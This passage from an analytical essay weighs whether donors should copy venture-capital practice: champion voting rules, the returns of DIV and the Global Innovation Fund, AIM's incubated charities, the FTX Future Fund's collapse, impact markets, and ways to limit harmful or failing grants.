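The champion rule misses projects that are fairly good in every respect, and it is best in the model only if a few very successful projects produce enough of the total value. The model also assumes that partners want the same thing. If they care more about their own pet projects, requiring only one vote makes it too easy to get those projects funded. Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that their example exaggerates the differences by assuming that partners' judgements are unrelated. The final version of the paper, *Catching outliers*, keeps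 the main conclusion that a champion rule is best when values are sufficiently heavy-tailed and that broader agreement is better otherwise.

If a donor's projects resemble late-stage companies, she has less reason to copy the rule that lets one expert overrule the rest of a committee. For example, a charity that distributes an established medicine needs competent staff, reliable suppliers and local support, and a serious weakness in any of them could ruin it. A committee looking for new medicines has more reason to use the rule.

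People also vote differently when one yes vote is enough to approve an investment. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke describe how the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson moved to a one-vote rule because it was rejecting companies that later succeeded. Its partners became much less willing to vote yes, and the change didn't have the effect they wanted.

Piezunka and Schilke reproduced this in experiments. In the first, 140 business students voted in teams on nine startups. They voted to fund an average of 3.89 when their team needed two votes to invest, and 2.86 when it needed one. When the researchers combined this experiment with a similar one, the number of investments per team didn't differ clearly between the two rules. In the second experiment, the rule had no clear effect on people who knew more about a startup than their teammates did.

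This caution fits Malenko and colleagues' model, in which partners also set themselves a higher standard when one vote is enough to fund a project. The rule is supposed to change which projects get money, not only how many. The experiments didn't test whether teams with a one-vote rule chose more unusual startups.

Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions*, compared the two approaches using real scores from a large US startup accelerator, which invested in the startups with the highest average scores. They worked out which startups it would have chosen based on each one's single highest score, as a stand-in for having a champion. They then compared the 48 startups that qualified only on average score with the 63 that qualified only on highest score.

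The startups favoured by average score were 11 percentage points less likely to close. But among the 79 with a known later valuation, those favoured by a champion were worth about 46% more, though this difference could fairly easily be due to chance. The accelerator funded only the startups favoured by average score, so its money and advice may explain why fewer of them closed. The judges also knew that their scores would be averaged. Piezunka and Schilke's results suggest that they might have scored more cautiously if one high score had been enough for funding.

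A champion rule also gives each person's biases more influence. Judges who scored applications alone gave 8–11% higher scores to startups whose founders shared their gender, ethnicity or university. Fitzgerald and Ray found no such preference after the judges had interviewed the founders together and discussed them. A donor could therefore let one person make the final decision but have several colleagues question the applicant first.

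## Results from philanthropic portfolios

Researchers need a funder's full record, including the failures, to learn whether the benefits of a few very successful grants outweigh the cost of all the others. The closest test so far used grants from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) started in 2010 to fund new ways of reducing poverty.

DIV copied staged funding from venture investors. It gave up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a careful test and up to $15 million to expand a project with good evidence. Companies, charities, researchers and governments could all apply, in any field. By 2022 it had made 252 awards from 11,762 applications, or about one in 47, according to USAID (2022).

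Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who co-founded DIV, and three colleagues studied its early awards in *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021). They included all 43 awards from 2010 to 2012, which went to 41 projects. Kremer's *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (2023) lists the projects, which included cheap reading glasses, solar power, voter report cards, a self-test for pre-eclampsia and road safety stickers for minibuses.

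### How far the projects spread

The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that nine of the 41 projects (22%) reached more than a million people each. The whole portfolio reached about 99 million people, and five projects, about an eighth of the total, accounted for more than 75 million of them. Reach was concentrated in a few projects, much as venture returns are concentrated in a few companies. But reach is a crude measure of good, because it counts someone who gets a pair of glasses the same as a child saved from a fatal illness by clean water.

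The table shows Kremer's results by stage. The last column divides people reached by money spent.

| Stage | Awards | Total awarded | Share reaching over 1 million people | People reached per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 24 | $2.4 million | 17% | 8.3 |
| Test | 18 | $9.6 million | 25% | 8.1 |
| Expansion | 1 | $7.4 million | 100% | 0.3 |

(Kremer's slides give 3.3 for the expansion award, but that appears to be the cost in dollars per person.)

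The differences in success rates could be due to chance. Still, the 24 pilots together cost a third as much as the one expansion award and reached nine times as many people, which supports the case for funding many cheap tests. The expansion award may also have been a good choice, because it paid for water treatment dispensers, and the smaller number of people it reached may have gained much more from them.

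### What DIV got for its money

Kremer and colleagues lacked good data to put a dollar value on the benefits of most of the 41 projects, so they valued only five of the nine largest and compared the total with the cost of all 41. If the benefits of those five exceed the cost of the whole portfolio, the portfolio has paid for itself even if the other 36 achieved nothing.

For each of the five, they calculated:

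benefit credited to DIV = people reached × net benefit per person × DIV's share of the cost of developing the project

For example, tea pickers who received reading glasses in a trial became 22% more productive. The researchers assumed that other users would gain only half as much. The project distributed 6.8 million pairs in 43 countries. DIV had paid $430,000, about 5% of the development cost, so the researchers credited it with 5% of the benefits, or $31.8 million, 74 times what it spent. They also credited DIV with $2.6 million for the minibus stickers, which cut accidents by a quarter in a Kenyan trial. That was about 13 times its grant of $207,000.

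The five projects produced $281 million in credited benefits by 2019, and the whole portfolio cost $16 million, including administration. DIV's spending therefore produced at least $17 in benefits per dollar. Duflo and Kremer (2023) put the social rate of return above 143%, compared with DIV's original target of 15%.

Even large errors in the estimates wouldn't turn the portfolio into a loss, because the glasses and stickers alone produced benefits worth twice its cost. The other three projects (the water dispensers, software for community health workers and digital monitoring of attendance) account for almost 90% of the credited benefits, so the exact ratio of benefits to costs depends heavily on how well the researchers valued those.

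The weakest step is the division of credit. Since 5% of the glasses project's benefits came to $31.8 million, the whole project produced about $636 million. DIV made a difference of $636 million if the project would have collapsed without it, but almost none if another donor would have stepped in. Kremer acknowledges that the method doesn't settle what would have happened otherwise. The figure of $17 is therefore a minimum for the benefits credited to DIV, not for the difference DIV made, and only if the other 36 projects did no serious harm.

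Kremer also had a stake in the result, as he discloses that he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the projects. The published figure has risen over time. USAID's *DIV 10 Year Look Back Report* gave an earlier estimate of $5 per dollar, which rose to $17 after the researchers updated their data and counted more kinds of benefit. The DIV Fund, DIV's successor, now advertises $39 on its home page without showing the calculation there.

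### What the successful projects had in common

In *Which Development Innovations Scale?*, Kremer and Thomas looked at awards from 2010 to 2014. Projects were more likely to reach a million people if they cost little per person, built on rigorous evaluations and used an existing distribution system, such as a government's or a large company's.

Kremer (2024) reports that, in the early portfolio, 63% of projects already tested in a randomised trial reached a million people, compared with 12% of the rest. Awards to teams that included development economists succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 6% for other teams.

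These percentages come from very few projects. The first pair is consistent with five successes out of eight projects and four out of 33. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but it doesn't prove that trials cause success. A project that has already passed a trial is more likely to succeed than an untested one, and economists may choose to work on ideas that look promising.

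Evidence and distribution have little to do with a founder's boldness. In DIV's largest successes, someone other than the founder often did most of the expanding. DIV paid for early tests in India of a teaching method that groups children by skill level instead of age. According to Duflo and Kremer, that evidence helped persuade Zambia's government to adopt the method almost nationwide and helped attract $25 million from philanthropists. Unlike a venture investor, a donor can succeed even if the organization it funded doesn't grow, because a government can copy the idea.

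DIV also chose its projects differently from most venture firms. Outside experts reviewed the applications, and DIV's staff gave their views but didn't advocate for particular projects. DIV's results therefore aren't evidence for or against letting one champion approve a project.

Kremer attributes the high returns to good opportunities that profit-seeking investors leave untouched. Inventors have patented more than 5,000 ways of controlling the European maize borer, a crop pest, but only five for the maize stalk borer, which mainly affects sub-Saharan Africa. A useful idea for African farmers may be easier to find because so few people are looking. If Kremer is right, a donor could get high returns in a neglected field without being unusually good at judging founders. Kremer advises social funds to "complement, rather than replicate, venture capital funds".

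### DIV after 2025

DIV closed in early 2025, when the Trump administration halted USAID's work and then dismantled the agency. More than 100 awards were still active, according to Devex's *New fund revives USAID’s ‘discovery engine’ outside of government*. Those projects faced what venture investors call financing risk.

DIV's leaders relaunched it in February 2026 as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from Coefficient Giving and an anonymous donor. Fortune (2026) reports that $20 million of this went to former recipients. At the planned rate of $25 million a year, slightly more than half of DIV's former budget, the remaining $28 million would last little more than a year. The Center for Global Development, a longtime supporter, says the fund has since opened its first call for applications. It adds that people criticised DIV in its early years for struggling to get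 its successes adopted more widely.

### A second fund with similar results

The Global Innovation Fund, which also backs early projects in poor countries, applied Kremer's method to its own investments. Its *Social Rate of Return* (2023) covers 38 projects that the fund first supported between 2015 and 2018. As with DIV, staff estimated the value of five fast-growing projects and compared that value with the cost of the whole portfolio.

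| Fund | Projects funded | Projects valued | Benefits credited to the fund | Cost of portfolio | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIV | 41 | 5 | $281 million | $16 million | at least $17 |
| Global Innovation Fund | 38 | 5 | $582 million | $99 million | at least $5 |

(The last figure is lower than 582 ÷ 99 because the fund discounts later benefits by 7% a year.)

Development Media International's radio broadcasts encouraging family planning produced 59% of the benefits that the Global Innovation Fund credited to itself. The fund assigned a value to preventing deaths in childbirth through these broadcasts. It took credit for 65% of the project's benefits but only 10% of those from One Acre Fund, which supports small farmers and produced more good in total.

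The fund usually claimed credit for a project's benefits in proportion to its share of the development costs. When it couldn't separate those from running costs, and thought the project would have failed or struggled without the latest round of funding, it used its share of that round instead. Staff acknowledge that there is no single correct method. Without Development Media International, the credited benefits would still be about 2.4 times the portfolio's cost before discounting, so the conclusion that benefits exceeded costs doesn't depend on one project. In its *2025 Impact Report*, the fund now claims $9 in benefits per dollar.

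Both funds' records support the idea that a few projects can produce enough benefit to justify the cost of all the rest. They don't show exactly how concentrated the benefits were, because the researchers didn't estimate the value of most projects. Both funds also backed ideas whose effects they could count within about ten years, so a donor who funds basic science or political campaigns can't assume the same pattern or returns.

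### An incubator that chooses the idea first

Staff at Ambitious Impact (AIM), formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, first research which kinds of project would do the most good per dollar, then recruit people to run them, which is almost the reverse of how a venture investor works. AIM has helped launch 50 nonprofits since 2018, according to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026). Founders receive two months of training, a co-founder and a seed grant of $50,000 to $200,000.

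AIM published estimates of how its charities were doing in *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* in 2023:

- 40% matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their field.
- 40% were in a "steady state", which meant they were doing some good but less, or with less certainty.
- 20% had closed or might close.

AIM's 40% success rate isn't comparable with the far lower rates in the venture records, because AIM had already rejected most ideas before anyone founded a charity, and it judged the results itself. Its middle category also includes every charity in its first year, however well it is doing. The categories don't show how much good each charity did, and one of the successes could have done more than all the others combined.

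AIM reports on its Charity Entrepreneurship donor page that around 20% of seed-stage charities close within two years. About 32% of new US businesses do. But a charity, unlike a business, can stay open without finding customers as long as donors fund it. AIM's best-known success is LEEP, which campaigns against lead paint and, by AIM's figures, now protects 46.6 million children at $1.66 each.

Outside reviewers have assessed some of AIM's charities, and AIM considers their reviews the best guide to which ones are on course to lead their field. But it warns that the reviews differ in method and depth, and that some mention a charity only briefly. AIM's charities had raised more than $68 million by 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *AIM*. Money raised is weak evidence of success, since donors may favour a charity because AIM chose it. Giving What We Can knows of no direct evaluation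 of the incubation programme.

An evaluation could measure what AIM adds by, for example, comparing what applicants who narrowly got into the programme and those who narrowly missed out achieved in the next five years. Without something like this, nobody can tell how much the ideas, the training, the people and AIM's reputation with donors each contribute to the results.

### The missing evidence on charity founders

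None of these results compare repeat founders with first-time founders, or founders' forecasts with what they achieved, so they can't show whether repeat or overconfident founders do better. The finding about economists on DIV's teams comes closest, but it concerns expertise in a field, not experience of founding. A donor who prefers bold or experienced founders is therefore relying on evidence from business.

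Coefficient Giving calls the value of a strong track record "one of our most consistent findings" but gives no figures. It uses "track record" to mean a record of good execution or insight, which an excellent scientist may have without founding anything.

AIM would be a good place to study founders because it supplies the ideas. If repeat founders did better there, the reason couldn't be that they had waited for a better idea, as they may have done in the Chinese business data. But 50 charities are too few to detect a modest difference. If 25 had repeat founders and 25 had newcomers, and about 40% succeeded overall, the gap would have to be about 27 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. That is three times the advantage that Gompers and colleagues found for venture-backed founders who had already succeeded.

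AIM could start by asking every new founder for a few forecasts, such as how many people their charity will reach in two years, and publishing the results once several groups have finished.

### Coefficient Giving's hits and misses

Coefficient Giving has made hits-based grants for about a decade and names three it considers large successes. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory, which applied machine learning to protein design when traditional funders were reluctant. Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Coefficient Giving was also the first major funder of the campaign to loosen US zoning rules so more homes can be built, and California and New York City have since passed significant reforms. From 2016 it funded campaigns against keeping hens in cages, which won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies.

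It also lists failures. Its funding for gene drives, a way of spreading genetic changes through wild mosquitoes, has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved anyone from malaria. After COVID-19 it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the proposed money. Many of its science grants led to completed research that didn't noticeably advance the field.

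These examples can't give a success rate, because Coefficient Giving chose them and doesn't say how many grants or how much money they represent. Baker was already a leader in the field, so that grant was a bet on an unproven method more than on an unproven person.

The organisation's forecasts are a more systematic record. By early 2022, Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, had scored more than 700 of them, and it published the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored about 0.22. Their probabilities were right on average at most levels of confidence, but they were overconfident when they gave 90% or more.

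This is reassuring about the forecasters' honesty but less so about their skill at picking winners, because a score of 0.22 is only slightly better than always saying 50%. Many of the forecasts also covered only the next two years. A forecaster can accurately predict whether a laboratory will publish a paper by next summer without being able to predict whether the paper will matter.

Estimates for long shots are much harder to check. If a donor estimates that every grant has a 10% chance of a huge success but the true chance is 5%, she would need about 240 grants with known results to have a good chance of noticing the error.

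### An attempt to count the hits

Peter Hurford, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, proposed a more direct test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* It would involve listing the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their greatest successes, and dividing the total by everything the foundations had spent. Hurford would accept that hits-based giving works if the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people.

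Hurford offered $1,500 for an answer and later raised this to $2,000. A revised plan narrowed the work to foreign aid. It would compare 20 grants from funders who took big risks with 20 from funders who relied on proven methods, and Hurford and a colleague would rank the grants without knowing which funder had made them. They expected the project to take about 70 hours. By August 2017 this version of it had stalled, because most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the existing records usually began after 2000.

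Hurford also gives figures that show how large a hit may need to be. Open Philanthropy had by then spent about $58 million on grants outside GiveWell's recommended charities, including $7.2 million (12.5%) on the cage-free campaigns. If all the other grants achieved nothing, the campaigns would have to do eight times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities for the $58 million to do as much good as it would have done at those charities.

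### Vaccine research and malaria nets

That comparison matters because a donor who avoids risky projects can instead pay for mosquito nets, which reliably save children from malaria. Even a risky portfolio that produces $17 of benefit for every dollar is a good choice only if she has no better use for the money.

In 2018 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared the cost-effectiveness of developing seven vaccines with that of giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. Four of the seven looked considerably worse than the nets. The worst, an Ebola vaccine, was about 40 times less cost-effective if 60% of people received it. At the same coverage, vaccines against smallpox, malaria and rotavirus looked better than the nets, but only by a factor of about two. Counting the full eradication of smallpox as a benefit of its vaccine made that vaccine look up to 30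 times better than the nets.

Suppose a donor had divided her money equally among the seven vaccines and, for simplicity, that three were twice as good as nets and four were a quarter as good. Her average result would be as good as buying nets, since (3 × 2 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 7 = 1. If the smallpox vaccine, one of the three better ones, were 30 times as good as nets instead of twice as good, her average would be five times as good. The case for the portfolio would then depend on whether it included the smallpox vaccine and on how much credit she could take for the eradication.

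The researchers' estimates were uncertain enough that different assumptions could have reversed the ranking. The estimates also covered only one field, where malaria nets are an unusually strong safe option. In a field without a comparable option, such as housing policy, a risky grant would be measured against a weaker alternative.

### Famous successes and a public failure

The best-known evidence for hits-based giving is still a few stories, including the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. The Rockefeller Foundation employed Norman Borlaug, whose high-yielding wheat many people credit with saving around a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded research on the pill when most of the medical establishment shunned it.

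These cases show that a donor can have an enormous effect, sometimes by funding what others won't. They are much weaker evidence that backing many long shots is a good strategy. McCormick is famous for supporting one line of research rather than dozens. It's also unclear whether either donor thought success was unlikely. If they didn't, the grants weren't the kind of bets that venture investors make.

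The Rockefeller case also differs from venture investing because the foundation ran the research itself instead of waiting for a bold founder to apply. Open Philanthropy's historical research found many cases in which a funder took a leading role in creating what became a major nonprofit, and it suggests that this is more common among charities than among companies.

The larger problem is that people choose the stories after seeing how the grants turned out. In a hypothetical example, donors make 1,000 bold grants and 1,000 cautious ones, each of $1 million. Two of the bold grants each do $300 million worth of good and the other 998 do nothing, while each cautious grant does $2 million worth. The bold grants cost $1 billion in total and do $600 million worth of good, a 40% loss, while the cautious ones cost the same and do $2 billion worth. But a book about great moments in philanthropy would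 include only the two successful bold grants, and a reader would conclude that boldness works.

Open Philanthropy has studied a casebook of 100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives since 1900, but a list of successes can't show how many similar initiatives failed. DIV's record covers only 41 projects, but it is more useful for judging how often projects fail because it includes every award from the period.

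Failures are harder to find, partly because few charities announce them. Evidence Action did announce one, a programme in Bangladesh called No Lean Season. It offered poor rural families a small loan so that one member could travel for work in the hungry months before the harvest. In an early trial, a similar offer had led many more families to send someone away to work, and those families ate better. But when Evidence Action tested the programme on a much larger scale in 2017, the loans didn't clearly increase migration, income or spending. Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019, citing both the disappointing results and problems with a local partner.

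No Lean Season had passed a randomised trial, which was one of the best predictors of success in DIV's portfolio, and GiveWell had named it a top charity, but it failed when it grew. Evidence Action discovered this because it paid for a second trial instead of just counting the loans it had made. Its donors could then fund something else.

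## Feedback and harm in giving compared with investing

Investors can usually tell that a company is failing without a trial like Evidence Action's, because customers stop buying, new investors stay away and the money runs out.

### What funders learn from results

In a feedback loop, the results of a decision reach the person who made it and change their next decision. Venture investors get this feedback from a company's sales, then from whether outsiders will pay more for its shares, and eventually from what they receive at the exit. Donors, by contrast, mostly see reports from grantees who hope for another grant.

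In his 1999 critique of venture philanthropy in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Mark Kramer wrote that charity executives usually face little pressure to change as long as they raise enough to cover their costs.

Suppose that 20 of a donor's 100 grantees have succeeded. All 20 send glowing reports, but so do 60 of the others, because they need the money or think things are going well. If the donor renews all 80 of these grants, three quarters of her renewals go to projects that failed.

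Investors' feedback can also mislead them. After the technology crash, Kramer argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Will 'Venture Philanthropy' Leave a Lasting Mark on Charitable Giving?* (2002) that venture capitalists had owed much of their success to a stock market that put huge values on companies without profits. The crash eventually corrected that mistake at the investors' expense, whereas a donor can keep believing in a useless project for as long as she has the money to fund it.

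Friendships between funders and grantees make this worse. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky argued that a hits-based funder shouldn't put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, since its staff are often friends with the best advisers and applicants. He proposed disclosing these ties, looking for the best opposing arguments and consulting colleagues who have no such ties. These precautions are sensible, but a donor may still hear only from the circle that recommended the grant, while an investor who backs a friend also learns whether strangers buy the friend's product.

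### Projects that do harm

An investor can lose at most the stake, but a donor's worst result can be much worse than a wasted grant, because she cares about how the project affects everyone.

A laboratory project that alters a virus to design a vaccine might have a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 15% chance of doing 80 units of harm through an accident, and a 75% chance of achieving nothing.

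expected value = 0.10 × 100 − 0.15 × 80 = 10 − 12 = −2

The world would be better off without the project, even though its funder can lose only the grant. A donor who records the accident as one more failure would put the expected value at +10. Backing many such projects doesn't help, because a hundred of them would do 200 units of net harm on average.

Making the project safer can be worth more than making it more likely to succeed. If better containment cut the chance of an accident from 15% to 5%, the expected value would rise from −2 to +6. Without better containment, the chance of success would have to rise from 10% to 18% to get the same improvement.

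*High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that applies venture capital ideas to giving, compares a donor to someone prospecting for gold. A commenter objects that nobody can find a negative amount of gold, whereas work funded by donors can backfire. The commenter's examples include dangerous experiments, harmful outreach campaigns and publicity for hazardous information.

Harmful projects also need only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. Letting a single champion approve a grant therefore makes more sense for reading glasses than for virus research, where a donor could give several people a veto.

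Risky giving may still be justified, since many projects can't do much harm and Karnofsky's approach already includes weighing the possible damage. But he also notes that his historical examples of hits concern the size of their effects, not whether those effects were good. A donor who wants to learn from past hits has to judge both.

### Why a 90% failure rate is a poor target

The failure rate of startups depends on how hard they are to build, how much money investors have, and how large the rewards are.

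Suppose investors pay $2 million for a stake that will be worth $40 million if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. They break even if the company has a 5% chance of success. If typical startups had a 50% chance, the same stake would be worth $20 million on average, so more investors would bid up share prices and fund weaker companies. More people would also leave their jobs to become founders. The success rate would fall until the weakest company funded was barely worth the investment.

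If the reward for success halves to $20 million, investors need a 10% chance of success to break even, so they stop funding the companies least likely to succeed. The failure rate falls, even though founding a company hasn't become any easier. Economists would call the failure rate an equilibrium, because at that rate nobody gains by funding more or fewer companies.

Difficulty still matters, since a harder problem means more failures for the same money. But venture investors' failure rate makes sense for a donor only if she has the same costs and rewards. If she could do $3 million worth of good by spending $1 million on a safe project, a risky $1 million project that would do $6 million worth of good is a better choice only if its chance of success is above 50%. For a project that would do $60 million worth of good, the threshold is 5%. She would waste money by accepting a 90% failure rate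 on projects with the smaller payoff, and might miss good bets by requiring a 50% success rate on those with the larger one.

Investors who fund too many long shots earn poor returns and struggle to raise another fund. Donors face no similar pressure to reach the right failure rate, so they have to work it out themselves.

### Buying services that already work

Plinth's *Philanthropy's Identity Crisis* argues that most giving is closer to procurement (buying services from suppliers) than to investing. Grants to youth clubs, food banks and malaria programmes pay for salaries, rent and supplies, and the funder's task is to buy as much good work as possible at a fair price.

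The argument depends on who owns the result. An investor has to spot a good company before other people do, because its shares become expensive once everyone agrees it is good. Plinth estimates that Uber's first investors could have made 5,000 times their money, while someone who bought shares a year before the essay appeared would have lost 2.5%. A donor owns no part of the good a charity does, so she can wait for proof and then fund more of what works.

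Large mistakes also matter more than brilliant choices in procurement. A youth club that fails to protect children can do more harm than several good clubs can offset. Plinth therefore recommends clear criteria, steady strategies and repeat grants to charities that have done well.

The essay recommends tools that automate checks on grant applicants, and Plinth sells such software, so Plinth has an interest in the conclusion. The essay also overstates its case when it claims that competition from other funders never removes a chance to do good. If other donors have already paid for every bed net a district needs, another $1 million of nets there achieves little. Karnofsky looks for neglected projects for this reason.

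Plinth makes an exception for problems without a proven solution. It suggests that funders set aside a small portion of their money for risky work and have different people run it. Its examples include early malaria vaccine research and Housing First, which gives homeless people a home before treating their other problems. Plinth says funders who buy proven services should then take over whatever succeeds, but rarely do.

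### Kramer's critique

Kramer called venture capital "the most dangerous metaphor of all" for philanthropy. He offered experience rather than data, and many of his objections concern how investors manage companies:

- Investors usually control their companies and can replace the founder. A foundation that took full control of a charity might endanger its own tax status.
- Companies often succeed by changing direction. A housing charity that switched to counselling might lose its grant.
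- Within a few years, successful companies no longer need their investors and the failures have disappeared. Charities of both kinds can struggle on for years, so the foundation's workload grows with every grant.

A donor can address the first two without a board seat, by withholding the next instalment and by funding a person's work on a problem instead of a fixed plan. The third is harder to address, although governments sometimes take over a successful project, as Zambia's did with the teaching method that DIV had helped to test.

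Kramer also objected that donors have no measure comparable to profit that could justify nine failures for one success. The studies of DIV and the Global Innovation Fund partly answer this objection, because a few projects produced enough measurable benefit to justify the spending on the rest. The objection still applies fully to donors who fund political campaigns or basic research.

In 2002 Kramer judged that venture philanthropy had produced only marginal benefits and no success on a national scale. This is weak evidence against hits-based giving, because most of those funds offered management help and avoided long shots. His argument about exits applies more widely. When a donor "exits", someone else has to start paying, and total charitable giving changes little from year to year. If other funders can take over only ten successful pilots a year, and donors double the number of pilots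 so that 20 succeed, ten will be left without a new funder.

Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks donors are better suited to long shots than investors are, because donors don't need a profit. An investor has little reason to fund a vaccine for people who can't afford it, however much good it would do.

That argument is strong on which projects donors can support, but weaker as a prediction of how they will behave. Plinth points out that a foundation earns nothing from its successes to offset the embarrassment of its failures, so its staff drift towards safe grants. A donor also doesn't need good results to keep her money, so she can be patient, but she can also go on making bad choices.

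### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund shows what a donor can do with few constraints. Its staff launched it in February 2022, with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. They planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. The fund gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One regrantor got a grant approved within 24 hours for a law student who had to answer a law firm's job offer, and the student went into biosecurity research instead.

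Staff screened the regrantors' proposals mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community. They thought they were avoiding harmful grants better than expected, but it was too early to judge the new projects. They also paid regrantors partly according to whether the fund later backed the same projects itself. This gave regrantors quick feedback on what the fund's staff thought of a project, but not on what it achieved.

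The staff had planned better tests. They decided partly at random who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, which could have allowed a fair comparison. They also intended to review the programme in October.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, after apparently using customers' money to cover losses at an affiliated hedge fund. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Some university researchers lost funding they had counted on, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by ABI. FTX's bankruptcy managers recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's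 legal team.

FTX was still suing the prediction market company Manifold Markets and its charitable offshoot for at least $1,508,000 in September 2026, according to Piancey (2026) in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. That is roughly the Future Fund's $1 million investment in the company plus its $500,000 grant for the charity.

This case can't show whether quick, confident grants work. The grants lost their funding because FTX collapsed, and a slow committee with the same source of money would have lost it too. Spreading money over hundreds of projects also doesn't protect them if they all depend on one company. With 50 independent projects, each with a 6% chance of a large success, there is a 5% chance that none succeeds. If there is also a 10% chance that the funder collapses first and every project fails as a result, the chance of no success rises to 14%.

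People disagree about what the fund's staff should have noticed. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *A simple point about existential risk* (2022) that hardly anyone involved had seen the threat to the fund, which made him doubt their ability to predict threats to humanity. Jeff Kaufman's *If Professional Investors Missed This* (2022) rejected a related criticism, that FTX had obviously been a fraud from the start. According to a comment on *How could we have avoided this*, forecasters on the website Metaculus had given FTX a 1% chance of defaulting on customers' money in 2022. One missed event is weak evidence about anyone's forecasting, and predicting fraud at one company is a different skill from estimating the risk of a pandemic.

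But the investors' mistake doesn't fully excuse the fund's, because the investors had less at stake. The venture firm Sequoia put $150 million from a $6.5 billion fund into FTX, and $75 million from a separate hedge fund, according to PYMNTS. Its partner Alfred Lin said FTX had misled the firm. He later said Sequoia would probably make the same investment again and had lost only 2–3% of its growth fund, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *How VCs could have avoided FTX* (2023). That risk may be reasonable for an investor with many other companies, but a charity with one funder has more reason to ask where the money comes from and to keep a reserve.

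### Instalments, forecasts and outside evaluation

Donors can create some of the feedback that investors get from markets, for example by paying in instalments and releasing each one only if the grantee has reached a result that both sides agreed beforehand. Venture philanthropists did this in the 1990s, though Kramer notes that effective foundations had already been setting clear expectations for decades. Instalments save money only if the donor is willing to stop paying when a grantee misses an agreed result.

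A grantee that hits its target may not be doing good. Suppose a job-training charity must get 500 people into work within six months. It can recruit people who would soon have found jobs anyway, hit the target and help almost nobody. Grantees can also negotiate easy targets. A donor can make it harder to recruit selectively or set easy targets by asking an outsider to compare the trainees with similar people who had no training.

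Scoring recorded forecasts measures the forecaster's judgement, and Coefficient Giving has scored hundreds of its own. But a forecaster can improve an average score by adding easy questions, such as whether a grantee will hire someone by June. Errors about rare disasters also have little effect on scores. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 5%. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, someone who always says 5% will average 0.0475. Someone who always says 1%, a fifth of the true chance, will average 0.0491, which is almost as good.

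Outside evaluation comes closest to measuring the good a grant does. NOVAH, a charity that AIM helped start in 2024, makes a radio drama meant to prevent violence between partners in Rwanda, and is testing it in a randomised trial with 2,400 couples. Even a trial can mislead if it relies on what people say, because couples who have heard the drama may learn which answers sound right without changing how they behave. A grantee that chooses its own evaluator can also choose the questions most likely to make it look good. And a trial can't show whether a grant prevented a pandemic.

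### Prizes paid after success

A donor can also wait and pay for results. The Astral Codex Ten post *Impact Markets* describes a system in which someone with a plan to end malaria in Senegal sells shares in the project to investors. If the project works, a foundation buys the shares and the investors profit. The foundation no longer has to predict which projects will succeed, and if one in ten does, it has far fewer to examine.

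The price measures what later funders think the project achieved. But *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* warns that investors gain from a success and lose no more from a disaster than from an ordinary failure. Suppose the virus project costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of success, and a foundation would pay $10 million if it succeeded. Investors would make an average profit of $500,000 from a project that does more harm than good.

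Foundations could promise to pay only for projects that looked worthwhile at the start. But when a project turns out well, people easily remember it as a sensible bet, and one careless buyer is enough to keep the shares valuable.

One commenter suggests that founders put down a deposit and lose it if the project does harm. With a 15% chance of harm, the deposit would have to exceed about $3.3 million to make the virus project unprofitable, and few founders of good projects could afford that. Another proposal would make founders buy insurance that pays for any damage, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the danger. But no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so insurance would be least effective for the disasters donors most need it to cover.

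A team building one of these markets replied that ordinary prizes already carry some of the same risk. It compared giving up on the idea to giving up on self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. The team has run a small contest, and Manifold Markets has experimented with the certificates. Prizes seem safest for work that can't do much damage, such as writing software or distributing nets.

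### Helping founders close a project

All of these methods work better if grantees can admit failure without serious personal loss. A founder who reports that her charity isn't working may lose her salary, her staff and her reputation. A donor could promise a few months' pay and help finding another job to any founder who closes a project and publishes what went wrong. If $300,000 of a grant remains and the closing payment is $40,000, the donor saves $260,000 when the founder closes a hopeless project.

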